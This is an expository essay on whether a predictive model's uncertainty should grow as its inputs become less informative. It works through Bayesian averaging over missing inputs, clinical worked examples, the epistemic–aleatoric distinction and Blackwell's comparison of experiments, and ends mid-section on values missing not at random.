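# Whether a model's uncertainty should grow as its inputs become less informative, and whether large models meet this standard

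## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how a predictive system should express doubt about its answers. One standard in this field holds that a system's uncertainty should increase as its inputs become less informative. For example, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, describe a patient who has been tired for two months. The history alone may suggest iron deficiency, but a careful clinician orders more blood tests, which may reveal celiac disease, an autoimmune condition in which the body absorbs iron poorly. If a doctor asks a language model to diagnose this patient with and without the blood results, the model should be less sure of its answer without them.

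Laboratory results affect how often models find the right diagnosis. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) gave two March 2024 chatbots 36 difficult cases from real patients, none previously published as far as they could tell, and asked for at least 25 possible diagnoses per case. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 64% of cases with the laboratory results and 42% without them. Gemini 1.5 fell from 58% to 39%. The study did not record the models' confidence, so we cannot tell whether it fell along with accuracy. Missing results do not always matter this much. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025), the best models named the right diagnosis in 98.3% of common cases from the history and physical examination alone. A model that became very unsure in those cases merely because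 it had no laboratory results would be underconfident.

### The terms

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to the possible answers, given its input. For the tired patient it might be 0.6 for a poor diet, 0.3 for celiac disease and 0.1 for slow bleeding (the numbers are invented). Two common measures summarize such a distribution in one number. Confidence is the probability of the leading answer, here 0.6. Entropy measures the spread over all the answers: H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, the example's entropy is about 0.90 nats. If the remaining 0.4 were spread evenly over four other answers, confidence would stay at 0.6 while entropy rose to about 1.23 nats. So a system can become less sure by one measure and not by the other.

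The word "Bayesian" refers to a rule for revising beliefs. Write θ for an unknown quantity and D for the data. The prior p(θ) is the probability distribution over θ before the data come in, and the posterior p(θ | D) is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

In a neural network θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which a large language model has billions. Ordinary training keeps one fitted set. Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods that keep a probability distribution over the parameters, or over the functions that the network can compute. To predict an answer y for an input x, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior:

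p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This averaging over an unobserved quantity, weighted by its probability, is called marginalisation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that a posterior that leaves the parameters very uncertain gives a correspondingly wide predictive distribution, and that this part of the uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data.

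The integral runs over θ and treats the input x as given, so it describes parameter uncertainty, the doubt about which fitted model is right. More training data reduce that doubt. The tired patient's missing blood tests cause missing-input uncertainty, because this patient's antibody level can be learned only from a blood sample, not from more patient records in the training set. The field usually calls uncertainty "epistemic" if more data could remove it and "aleatoric" if it is noise that more data could not remove, but these labels do not settle where a missing input belongs. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can get either label depending on the chosen model and its features. The effect of blood values on the diagnosis counts as noise in a model that has no input for them, but if the model has such an input, a missing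 value is a gap that somebody could fill.

Language models produce text a small piece at a time and do not directly report a distribution over complete answers, so researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers. The entropy of those counts is the response entropy, and the share of the most frequent answer is the sampling-based confidence. Researchers can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, which is its stated confidence. They can check either kind of confidence for calibration, which means that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right.

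### Who claims it

The wording of the requirement comes from Stef van Buuren, a statistician at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Utrecht University. In the introduction to *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (May 2026), he attributes the view that "uncertainty should increase as inputs become less informative" to recent work in Bayesian deep learning. He cites one source for this, a position paper by 25 researchers titled *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024).

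That paper, which first appeared in February 2024 and then in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues broadly for Bayesian deep learning, a neglected set of methods. Papamarkou and colleagues hold that these methods could give large models better uncertainty estimates, let them learn from smaller datasets and help them adapt to new domains, and that the main obstacle is the computation they require. The passage closest to van Buuren's sentence concerns inputs that are ambiguous or unlike the training data. They write that a Bayesian model "can signal its lack of confidence" on such inputs through its probabilities, and that in safety-critical work a system with high uncertainty can hand the case to a human expert. They also call the approach valuable where data are limited or noisy, and mention the option of delaying a decision until more data have reduced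 the uncertainty. As a question for future work, they ask how to marginalise over the latent variables that language models generate. The conclusion mentions reliability, safety and trust in general terms. The appendices cover inference methods, evaluation metrics, software and applications, and contain no stronger claim than these passages.

The requirement is van Buuren's reading of Papamarkou and colleagues, who do not state it themselves. They describe what a Bayesian model can do on a difficult input, whereas he describes what any predictive system should do, and he compares a fuller and a poorer input to the same question. Most of the 2024 paper is about uncertain parameters, while van Buuren writes of "unobserved quantities" in general, which include the missing parts of an input. His extension is natural, since a Bayesian reasoner averages over unknown inputs by the same rule as over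 unknown parameters, but the citation does not show that 25 specialists have endorsed it.

In his abstract, van Buuren takes the criterion from a better source, the literature on multiple imputation. Donald Rubin set out this method for incomplete datasets in a 1987 book, and van Buuren has written a textbook on it. The statistician fills each gap several times with random draws, analyses every completed dataset, and estimates the uncertainty due to the gaps from the spread of the results. Van Buuren gives the example of a survey in which some people's body-mass index is missing. If the analyst instead fills each gap with the average for similar people, the filled-in values bunch together, too few are extreme, and the estimate of how many people are obese comes out too low. Like the requirement, this literature has always been about missing values. Van Buuren applies the criterion to language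 models by treating each sampled answer as if the model had silently filled in the missing text.

The best-known example in the 2024 paper shows a different problem, overconfidence when no information is missing. On 23 January 2024 Papamarkou and colleagues asked two chatbots whether "osmium tetroxide" was the official chemical name of OS(=O)(=O)O, and how confident they were in percent. The string is standard notation for sulfuric acid. Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, answered yes with 100% confidence, and Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, answered yes with 90%. Both systems are now several generations old, so these results are no guide to current models. The question also contained everything a chemist would need to answer it, so a test of the requirement would have to ask it twice, with part of the input withheld the second time.

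Papamarkou has since been more guarded about language models. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026), of which he is the corresponding author, acknowledges in its abstract that the usefulness and feasibility of Bayesian approaches "remain unclear for LLM inference". It proposes putting Bayesian reasoning into the software that coordinates language models and tools, deciding which tool to call or which expert to consult. That software would assign probabilities to the unknowns of the task and update them as results arrive, and the language models it coordinates would not have to be Bayesian. Someone who accepts this proposal could still want the whole system to become less certain when information is missing, without expecting the same of the language model's own probabilities.

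### Three readings

Van Buuren writes in some places that uncertainty should "increase" as information goes missing, and in others that it should "scale with" the amount missing. He also credits response entropy with following the loss in accuracy. These are three different standards. The directional reading requires only that uncertainty rise when information is removed. The proportional reading requires that it rise with the amount removed, so a system should be less sure when half of a file's pages are missing than when a tenth are. The calibrated reading requires that confidence fall by as much as accuracy does. If losing the blood tests lowers the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, confidence should fall by 30 points.

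Li and colleagues give the calibrated reading its clearest form. They call a question together with the particular facts shown to the model an evidence state, x. Let p*(x) be the probability that the model answers correctly from that state, and c(x) its confidence before answering. They require ordinary calibration across all states, and they also require that for any two states s and t of the same problem

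c(x_t) − c(x_s) ≈ p*(x_t) − p*(x_s).

One of Li and colleagues' medical cases shows why all of this is needed. A two-day-old boy vomits bile, has not passed stool since birth and has a swollen abdomen. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The researchers showed Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, different parts of the file and sampled ten answers for each set of evidence. They measured its confidence by asking whether it had enough information and taking the probability it gave to answering now rather than seeking more.

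| Evidence shown to the model | Share of answers correct | Confidence before any extra training |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy and physical examination | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model passes the directional test here because its confidence never rises when evidence is removed. It fails badly on the calibrated reading, because cutting the full file down to the history lowers accuracy by 80 points but confidence by only 4. A proportional rule would not fix this, because it counts sections of the file, and they differ in how much they help. Adding the X-ray to the history raises the success rate by 0.20, adding the biopsy raises it by another 0.60, and then adding the physical examination leaves it unchanged. These figures come from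 one patient and ten answers per state, so their exact values mean little, but Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in encyclopedia questions that depend on three paragraphs. Given any two of the three, the model did well only if one of them was the final paragraph in the chain of reasoning.

Ordinary calibration is also too weak. The five success rates in the table average 0.60, so a model that reported 0.60 in every row would be perfectly calibrated over those rows, but its reports would not indicate that the biopsy was missing. This is why the requirement has a separate condition on changes. Because p*(x) is the model's success rate, the target depends on both the model and the file. Evidence that is enough for one model may not be enough for another that has less medical knowledge.

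An uncertainty measure can rise when a model loses information and still become worse at identifying wrong answers. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) reports experiments that removed either the recording or the question from multiple-choice tests about sounds. Without the recording, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points and uncertainty rose, as the directional reading requires. But the scores separated wrong answers from right ones less well. AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, fell by 0.108 for one measure and by a similar amount for an entropy measure. Without the question, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2% and uncertainty hardly changed, possibly because options such as "a dog barking" and "a car horn" let a model match the recording to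 an answer without seeing the question.

These differences matter to someone who has to act on an answer. Suppose that a wrong diagnosis does 20 times as much harm as a biopsy, and that the biopsy settles the matter. Skipping the biopsy is then the better choice only when the diagnosis has more than a 95% chance of being right. The untrained model's confidence on the newborn's history is 0.96, which is above that threshold, but its answers are right one time in five. Although its confidence fell when the evidence was removed, a doctor relying on it would still skip the biopsy. A system that lowered its confidence by a fixed step for every absent section would instead order unnecessary tests in the common cases that models already get right without them. The 95% threshold assumes that confidence matches the chance of being right, and only the calibrated reading requires this.

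Gillis and Trappenberg note that a confident wrong answer may go unquestioned, whereas reported uncertainty gives a human the chance to step in. But a doctor who sees only a low confidence figure still does not know what to do next, because the figure mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If the doubt comes from a missing input, as with the newborn, the remedy is to ask for the biopsy. If it comes from the model's parameters, because the disease hardly featured in its training data, further tests may barely reduce it, and the case should go to a person who knows the disease.

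## How a missing input widens a Bayesian prediction

In an invented example, 40% of patients with certain symptoms test positive on a blood test. The probability of disease is 0.9 after a positive result and 0.05 after a negative one. If the laboratory loses the sample of a patient with these symptoms, the probability that the patient has the disease is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. The general argument for the requirement is the same calculation with symbols instead of numbers.

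### Averaging over the missing part

Write x_obs for the part of the input that a system has and x_mis for the part that it lacks. The probability of an answer y, given only the observed part, is

p(y | x_obs) = ∫ p(y, x_mis | x_obs) dx_mis = ∫ p(y | x_obs, x_mis) p(x_mis | x_obs) dx_mis.

The first step sums the joint probability of the answer y and each possible value of the missing part. The second step writes each joint probability as the probability of the missing value times the probability of y given that value. For a test with two possible results, the integral is a sum of two terms, which gives the 0.39 above. The equation is exact and holds for any consistent set of probabilities.

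Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from this equation in *Knockout* and point out that filling a gap with a single value treats that value as certain. In the example, the most frequent result is negative, and filling it in gives a disease probability of 0.05. Filling in a positive result gives 0.9. Both answers are much more confident than the correct probability of 0.39.

### How much wider the prediction becomes

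Two identities measure the effect. The law of total variance applies when y is a number, so let y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise:

Var(y | x_obs) = E[Var(y | x_obs, x_mis)] + Var(E[y | x_obs, x_mis]).

The outer expectation and the outer variance both run over the possible values of the missing part. In the example, the equation becomes 0.2379 = 0.0645 + 0.1734. The first term on the right is the average variance that would remain after the test. The second is the variance of the two possible predictions, 0.9 and 0.05, around their average of 0.39. Since the second term cannot be negative, the variance without the test is at least as large as the average variance with it.

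The second identity concerns entropy and works for any set of answers:

H(y | x_obs) − E[H(y | x_obs, x_mis)] = I(y; x_mis | x_obs) ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the answer and the missing part. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) derives this identity for experiments in general, following Lindley (1956) and DeGroot (1962). It rewrites the expected fall in entropy as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first is the joint distribution of the answer and the missing part, and the second is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so on average, observing the missing part never raises the entropy, and lowers it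 whenever that part has any bearing on the answer.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Probability of disease | Entropy (bits) | Confidence in the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | | 0.39 | 0.965 | 0.61 |
| Positive | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.90 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.95 |
| Average over both results | | 0.39 | 0.359 | 0.93 |

The test therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.965 − 0.359 = 0.606 bits, or about 0.42 nats. The guarantee holds only on average over possible results, and a single surprising result can still leave a doctor less sure than before.

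The derivation supports the directional reading of the requirement, on average. It also supports the calibrated reading if both factors in the integral are correct. A doctor who always picks the likelier answer would be right 93% of the time with the test and 61% without it, and the confidence column shows the same 32-point fall. The derivation does not support the proportional reading, because mutual information depends on what is missing, not on how much is missing.

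The same two factors also determine whether a lost test is worth repeating. In *Marformer*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them to compute the value of information, which is the expected harm that an observation prevents by changing a decision. Suppose that leaving the disease untreated does 10 units of harm and treating a healthy patient does 5. Without the test, treating is the better choice, with an expected harm of 0.61 × 5 = 3.05. With the test, the doctor treats only after a positive result, and the expected harm falls to 0.5. Repeating the test is therefore worth 2.55 units, and the doctor should order it if it costs less than that.

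### Why a distribution over the parameters is not enough

Bayesian deep learning usually averages over the parameters θ instead, computing p(y | x, D) with the input x held fixed. The weights in this average reflect how well each parameter setting fits the training data, not how likely this patient is to have a positive blood test.

In two imaginary hospitals, the disease has probability 0.9 after a positive test and 0.05 after a negative one. Among patients with these symptoms, 40% test positive in the first hospital and 5% in the second. Each hospital trains a Bayesian neural network on a very large number of complete records. Both posteriors over the parameters end up on the same function, since the relation between test and disease is the same in both places. But when the test is missing, the correct probability of disease is 0.39 in the first hospital and about 0.09 in the second. The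 shared function can't produce both answers, because they also depend on the share of patients who test positive, which the training did not require the networks to learn.

The software still needs a number for the missing test result. Suppose the network is a simple logistic model that codes a positive test as 1 and a negative test as 0. If the first hospital enters the average, 0.4, the model returns a probability of 0.29, which is wrong because the model's curve between the two results is not a straight line. Every parameter setting that remains plausible under the posterior gives almost the same probability, so averaging over the parameters does not correct the error.

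A full Bayesian treatment contains both averages, one inside the other:

p(y | x_obs, D) = ∫ [ ∫ p(y | x_obs, x_mis, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ] p(x_mis | x_obs, D) dx_mis.

The inner integral accounts for uncertainty about the parameters, and the outer one for uncertainty about the missing input. Uncertainty about the missing input keeps the entropy in the example at 0.965 bits even with unlimited records. A network trained only to predict y from complete inputs supplies the inner integral but lacks the model of x_mis needed for the outer one. Its predictions may still widen when someone blanks out an input, for instance because the blank looks unlike the training data, but the amount of widening need not reflect what the missing value could have been.

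### Where the distribution of the missing part can come from

In the early 1990s, Ahmad and Tresp, at Siemens, worked out the outer integral for neural networks in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*. They observed that a network trained by backpropagation, still the standard method, does not provide the distribution of its inputs. They compared it with networks built from Gaussian functions, which are bell-shaped bumps. The bumps can be placed where the training examples lie, so their placement reflects how common each kind of input is. Such a network can compute the integral exactly by dropping the missing dimensions from each bump.

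The task was to recognize seven hand gestures from ten numbers that give the positions of the fingertips. If the thumb of an open hand is hidden, the gesture could be "four" or "five", and the model should give both some probability. If the little finger is hidden instead, the answer is still "five".

On complete inputs, the backpropagation network got 93.3% right, against 91.4% for the Gaussian network, which had learned the input distribution. Ahmad and Tresp then deleted inputs at random and counted how often the right gesture was among the top two. With half the inputs missing, the Gaussian network scored 90%. Ahmad and Tresp averaged the backpropagation network's outputs over the missing values too, but it did clearly worse because they had to treat all those values as equally likely. Filling in the mean also did worse, so good accuracy required both averaging over the missing values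 and weighting them by how likely they were.

*Efficient Methods for Dealing with Missing Data in Supervised Learning*, by Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad, introduced an approximation that needs little computation and lets any feedforward network use the method. It finds the training examples whose known inputs are closest to the new case, fills in the missing values from each in turn, runs the network on every completed input and averages the outputs, giving closer examples more weight. With ten neighbours and five of the ten inputs missing, it ranked the right gesture in the top two more than 90% of the time, against less than 60% for mean substitution. These scores measure only where the right gesture ranked, so they show that the averaging preserves accuracy but not whether the probabilities widened by the right amount.

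Replacing a missing input with its mean can give the right average prediction but understate the uncertainty. Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier show in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data* that the prediction is correct on average when the output depends linearly on the missing input and that input is independent of the others. They warn, however, that the missing input adds a potentially large variance, which a single filled-in value does not reflect.

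Current generative methods learn the distribution of the inputs with neural networks. *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (2026) describes one such method for data with several sources, such as images and text. When a source is missing, the system uses the source that is present to draw several samples of a compressed internal description, rather than reconstructing the missing source in full. It averages the predictions from these samples and measures how far the individual predictions lie from that average. This spread plays the same role as the second term in the law of total variance. If it is large, the missing source could change the answer.

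Another approach trains the predictor itself on incomplete inputs. At each training step, *Knockout* replaces a random selection of inputs with placeholder values. Suppose the lost blood test is one of these inputs. Among the training patients with these symptoms whose test has been replaced, 39% have the disease, and the usual training loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.39 for them. The network therefore learns the result of the integral without computing it or modelling the blood test.

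Nguyen and colleagues prove that this works under two conditions. The placeholder must lie outside the range of real values, since otherwise a missing test would look the same to the network as one that gave that value. The choice of what to hide must also be independent of the inputs and the answer. In simulations with nine inputs, up to three of them missing, their networks came closer to the best possible predictions than networks given mean values. A version that used the mean as its placeholder generally did worse than one with a placeholder outside the range. The regression results they emphasize compare central predictions, so, like the gesture experiments, they provide little evidence about width.

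The newest method of this kind, Singh and colleagues' Marformer, can learn from training data that already have gaps. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it predicts a probability distribution for every missing value from any set of observed ones. On synthetic data it matched or outperformed classical methods, in some cases even when those methods used the correct model family for the data. Singh and colleagues call their training frequentist because it needs no prior over the parameters. A system can therefore average correctly over missing inputs without Bayesian deep learning, and using a Bayesian neural network does not guarantee that it will.

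A network trained this way learns predictions for different sets of inputs, but nothing forces those predictions to be consistent with each other. It might predict 0.35 without the test even though its predictions with the test average 0.39. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of distributions may be incoherent in this sense. The two identities above hold exactly only for coherent probabilities, so they must be tested in a trained network.

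Some systems widen their predictions by a rule instead of averaging over the missing values. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) presents a model for data from clinics that do not all collect the same measurements. The model multiplies the width of an interval by a factor that grows with the estimated importance of the missing measurements, and a constant, β, controls how strongly the factor depends on that importance. This rule guarantees that the model passes the directional test, but passing the calibrated test depends on the choice of β and the estimates of importance. Averaging over the missing values does not require choosing such a constant.

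With all these methods, the right prediction depends on why a value is missing. Suppose that doctors leave 80% of negative results and 20% of positive results out of their reports. Among reports without a result, only one test in seven was positive, so the probability of disease is 0.17. For a patient whose sample the laboratory lost by accident, it is still 0.39. A model trained on the reports as they stand learns to predict 0.17, while one trained with results hidden at random learns to predict 0.39. *Missingness-aware Data Imputation via AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling* (2026) accounts for this difference by training two models together, one of the data and one of the process that makes entries go missing. Singh and colleagues justify their training only for data that are missing completely at random, meaning that the gaps are unrelated to any of the values.

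Language models learn from text that often leaves out information. Some case reports give the history, the laboratory results and the diagnosis, while others omit the results. A model trained to predict the next piece of text does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation follows the text so far. Its probability for a diagnosis after a history alone should therefore average over the results that such reports omit. This is a reason to expect some widening from a language model, even if its designers never considered missing inputs. But writers have reasons for what they omit, as in the example of the unreported results, so even a model that fits the text perfectly could give a probability of 0.17 when a doctor needs 0.39.

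### Epistemic or aleatoric

Researchers do not agree on what to call the uncertainty that a missing input causes. The standard measure splits the entropy of a prediction into two terms:

H(y | x, D) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x, D),

where the expectation runs over the posterior for θ. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. For a network that receives only the patient's symptoms and has seen unlimited records, the second term is zero. All 0.965 bits then count as aleatoric, which supposedly means that nothing can reduce them, although a blood test would remove 0.606 of them on average.

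*JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both parts, accepts this result and adjusts the definition. It holds that collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty and that measuring more features per sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty. On this view, the lost blood test causes aleatoric uncertainty. Tresp and colleagues illustrated the same situation in their 1990s work. They plotted an output that follows exactly from two inputs, with no noise, and then plotted it against one of the inputs alone, where it looks noisy.

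*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of methods for filling in missing values, finds both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in those values. It classes the uncertainty as aleatoric when a value can't be predicted from the observed ones, and as epistemic when it arises because the method has too few features or makes strong assumptions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues want to extend the word "epistemic" beyond parameters. In their proposal, epistemic uncertainty is whatever an available experiment can reduce, and an experiment can be any observation, including a reply from the user or a document from a search. For a language model with a request X and some additional context C, they measure the reducible part as

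H[P(Y | X)] − E[H(P(Y | X, C))],

which is the entropy identity again, with the context in the place of the missing input. For the patient, 0.606 bits are epistemic as long as someone can repeat the test. The remaining 0.359 are "effectively" aleatoric, until someone invents a better test.

Their main argument is practical. Most work on uncertainty in language models estimates total uncertainty and uses it to decide whether to accept or reject an answer. But a model asked to "write a post announcing a new post-doc position" is uncertain about length, tone and audience, and one question to the user could settle these, so rejecting the request would be pointless. High total uncertainty doesn't show that a question would help, though. A model predicting a fair coin flip should have one bit of entropy, and no clarification would lower it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier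 method that used total entropy to decide when to ask. They also object to a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues, which computes the right difference by generating possible clarifications of a question, but calls the result aleatoric because it comes from the data. Hou and colleagues then suggest reducing it by asking the user, although aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible.

The proposal has drawbacks that its authors partly admit. Someone must decide in advance which missing information to consider, and the calculation needs a distribution over its possible values. The authors suggest that the language model can often supply this distribution by generating plausible contexts. The calculation then depends on the accuracy of the model's p(x_mis | x_obs). If a model generated positive blood tests only 5% of the time, as in the second hospital, the test's estimated value would be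 0.15 bits instead of 0.606, and the model might not request it.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as the mutual-information term, which is the standard measure, and as the part that vanishes with more training data. In his example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while in a second region a hidden bit fixes every label. A prediction in the second region has an entropy of one bit, and the standard measure counts all of it as epistemic. More training data from the first region never reduces this uncertainty, but one observation from the second removes it completely. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data one can collect, and he divides it into three kinds: aleatoric, reducible by more of the same data, and reducible only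 by data from a different source. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) had already defined the reducible part as the fall in uncertainty that one expects from new data.

Young's hidden bit is common to all cases, while a blood result belongs to one patient, but only a different kind of observation would reduce the uncertainty about either. The older labels can therefore mislead. Engineers who label the 0.606 bits "aleatoric" may build a system that gives up on the case, and those who label them "epistemic" in the textbook sense may collect more training data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition avoids both mistakes because it specifies the observation that would reduce the uncertainty.

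## Why less information need not widen every prediction

In another invented example, 1% of a population has a disease. A test detects 99% of the people who have it and gives a false positive for 1% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 99 also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 50% chance of being ill, and the correct prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. If the laboratory loses this result, the correct probability returns to 1% and the entropy drops to 0.081 bits, so a correct reasoner is much more certain about this person without the result than with it.

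| Test result | Share of people | Probability of disease | Entropy (bits) | Confidence in the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.99 |
| Positive | 0.0198 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| Negative | 0.9802 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.9999 |
| Average over both results | | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.99 |

Only about one person in fifty gets a positive result, and a negative result removes almost all the doubt. Averaged over both results, the entropy falls from 0.081 to 0.021 bits, in line with the entropy identity.

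The test does not change average confidence. Even a positive result only makes the two answers equally likely, so a doctor who always picks the likelier answer is right 99% of the time with or without the test. A model can therefore reason perfectly and learn something from an observation without its average confidence changing.

### What holds on average

The general result goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets a person achieve any expected loss achievable with the other. Blackwell proves that this holds whenever the results of the first experiment are enough to simulate those of the second, adding random noise if necessary. Removing part of an input is a simple case, because anyone with the full input can ignore that part.

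His proof relies on the fact that the beliefs a person might reach with the fuller observation average out to the belief they would hold with the poorer one. In the example, 0.0198 × 0.50 + 0.9802 × 0.0001 gives 0.01. Now let U be any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The average of U over several beliefs then cannot exceed U at the average belief, so

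E[U(p(y | x_obs, x_mis))] ≤ U(p(y | x_obs)).

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives this short proof and also covers the converse. If one experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as another for every concave measure, its results can be used to simulate the other's. Blackwell proved this for two hypotheses in 1951. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and proves it without that limit on outcomes.

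*Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) defines the information in an experiment as the expected fall in uncertainty, and recommends choosing the measure of uncertainty to suit the purpose. Variance suits someone who must estimate a number and is penalized by the squared error, entropy someone who must report a whole distribution, and the probability of the most likely answer someone who must pick one answer. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) treats every concave measure that is zero under certainty as valid, because each one equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision.

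The inequality does not cover single observations. DeGroot writes in *Changes in Utility as Information* that it is "quite possible, and common to our experience" for an observation to leave a person more uncertain than before. He says such an observation does not contain negative information, because it shows that the earlier belief may have been misleading. He therefore measures the information in a result by how much better the new best decision is than the old one, judged by the new beliefs. When entropy measures uncertainty, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old. In the example, a positive result carries 2.33 bits of information even though it raises the entropy by 0.92 bits, while a negative result carries 0.014 bits. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) also distinguishes this divergence from the reduction in entropy, and notes that the two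 are equal in expectation. Both average 0.06 bits in the example.

Extra information can raise uncertainty in most cases and still lower it on average. In another of DeGroot's examples, a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 under one hypothesis, and anywhere between 1 and 4 under the other. One observer sees the exact value, and a second learns only whether it exceeds 2. If both start with even odds, the second observer always becomes two-thirds sure of one hypothesis, which is an entropy of 0.92 bits. The first becomes certain if the value is below 1 or above 3. Two times out of three, the value falls in between and the first observer's odds stay even, at 1 bit, which leaves the first observer less certain than the second. Averaged over all values, the first observer's entropy is only 0.67 bits, so the exact value is still the better observation.

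The guarantee also requires the measure to be concave, and a common sampling setting can violate this. Sampling from a language model at "temperature" T raises the probability of each possible next piece of text to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Van Buuren sampled at 0.7, which suppresses unlikely outputs. If the whole answer is a single piece of text, this turns a probability of 0.01 into 0.0014. If a model's underlying probabilities were exactly right in the 1% example, the entropy of its sampled answers at this temperature would average 0.020 bits with the test result and 0.015 bits without it. The model would appear to violate the requirement even on average, although its underlying probabilities satisfy it. The distortion matters most when one answer is already very likely.

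### Base rates and irrelevant material

A reasoner with no information about a case should predict the base rate, which may be far from uniform. Van Buuren gives the example of guessing a person's eye colour. With no context, a model should name colours in the proportions found in the population, and learning the person's hair colour should narrow its answers. If almost everyone in the population has brown eyes, the model should be almost certain of brown before learning anything about the person. It would be wrong to fault this model because its uncertainty doesn't approach the maximum as the input approaches nothing.

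A language model can also have learned the answer in training, so that the input adds nothing. Van Buuren asked GPT-4o mini which team represented the American Football Conference at Super Bowl 50, and it answered "Denver Broncos" every time, with or without the relevant paragraph. The answer was right, so its entropy of zero without the paragraph was not a fault. He counts 54 such questions in a sample of 400.

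Removing irrelevant material should not change a model's prediction, because that material has zero mutual information with the answer. Van Buuren shortened paragraphs by cutting from the end. If the first sentence contains the answer, deleting the rest need not make a model less sure. He acknowledges that cutting did not remove relevant content evenly across questions.

Researchers can test this by adding uninformative material. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study guessing games in which a model receives one clue after another. In some runs they replace a real clue with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". A model that becomes more confident after this exchange is responding to the length of the conversation. Li and colleagues include a similar control, in which the model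 sees only paragraphs that are related to the question but do not help answer it.

An input's relevance can depend on what else is known. Young gives an example with two independent coin flips, J and Y, and a sensor that reports whether they match. The sensor alone leaves Y at 1 bit of entropy, and so does J alone, but together they determine Y. Deleting J therefore makes Y less certain only if the sensor reading is present.

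Young uses the example to show that the guarantee does not cover the part of uncertainty usually called epistemic, which here is the mutual information between Y and the hidden J. Before the sensor reading, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so this part is zero. After the reading, it is 1 bit, though the total entropy is the same. An added observation can therefore increase epistemic uncertainty even on average. Researchers who measure only this part could find that it falls when information is removed, even if the model reasons correctly.

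### Values that are missing for a reason

A missing value can itself be evidence, as with the negative results that doctors left out of their reports. Consider a complaint for which 10% of patients have a certain disease. Doctors order a test for 95% of the patients who have it and 30% of those who do not, because they notice signs that they do not write down. Out of 1,000 patients, 5 with the disease and 630 without it go untested. The correct probability of disease for an untested patient is 5/635, or 0.8%, and the entropy is 0.07 bits. Among tested patients whose results have not yet come back, 26% have the disease and the entropy is 0.83 bits, so predictions for them should be less certain than for patients with no test ordered.

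Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, given the values that remain visible, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing values. They call data "missing not at random" if it still does. The untested patients belong to the second kind, since most of them would have tested negative. A correct reasoner must then treat the gap as an observation. If R records which entries are missing, the average from the previous section becomes

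p(y | x_obs, R) = ∫ p(y | x_obs, x_mis, R) p(x_mis | x_obs, R) dx_mis.

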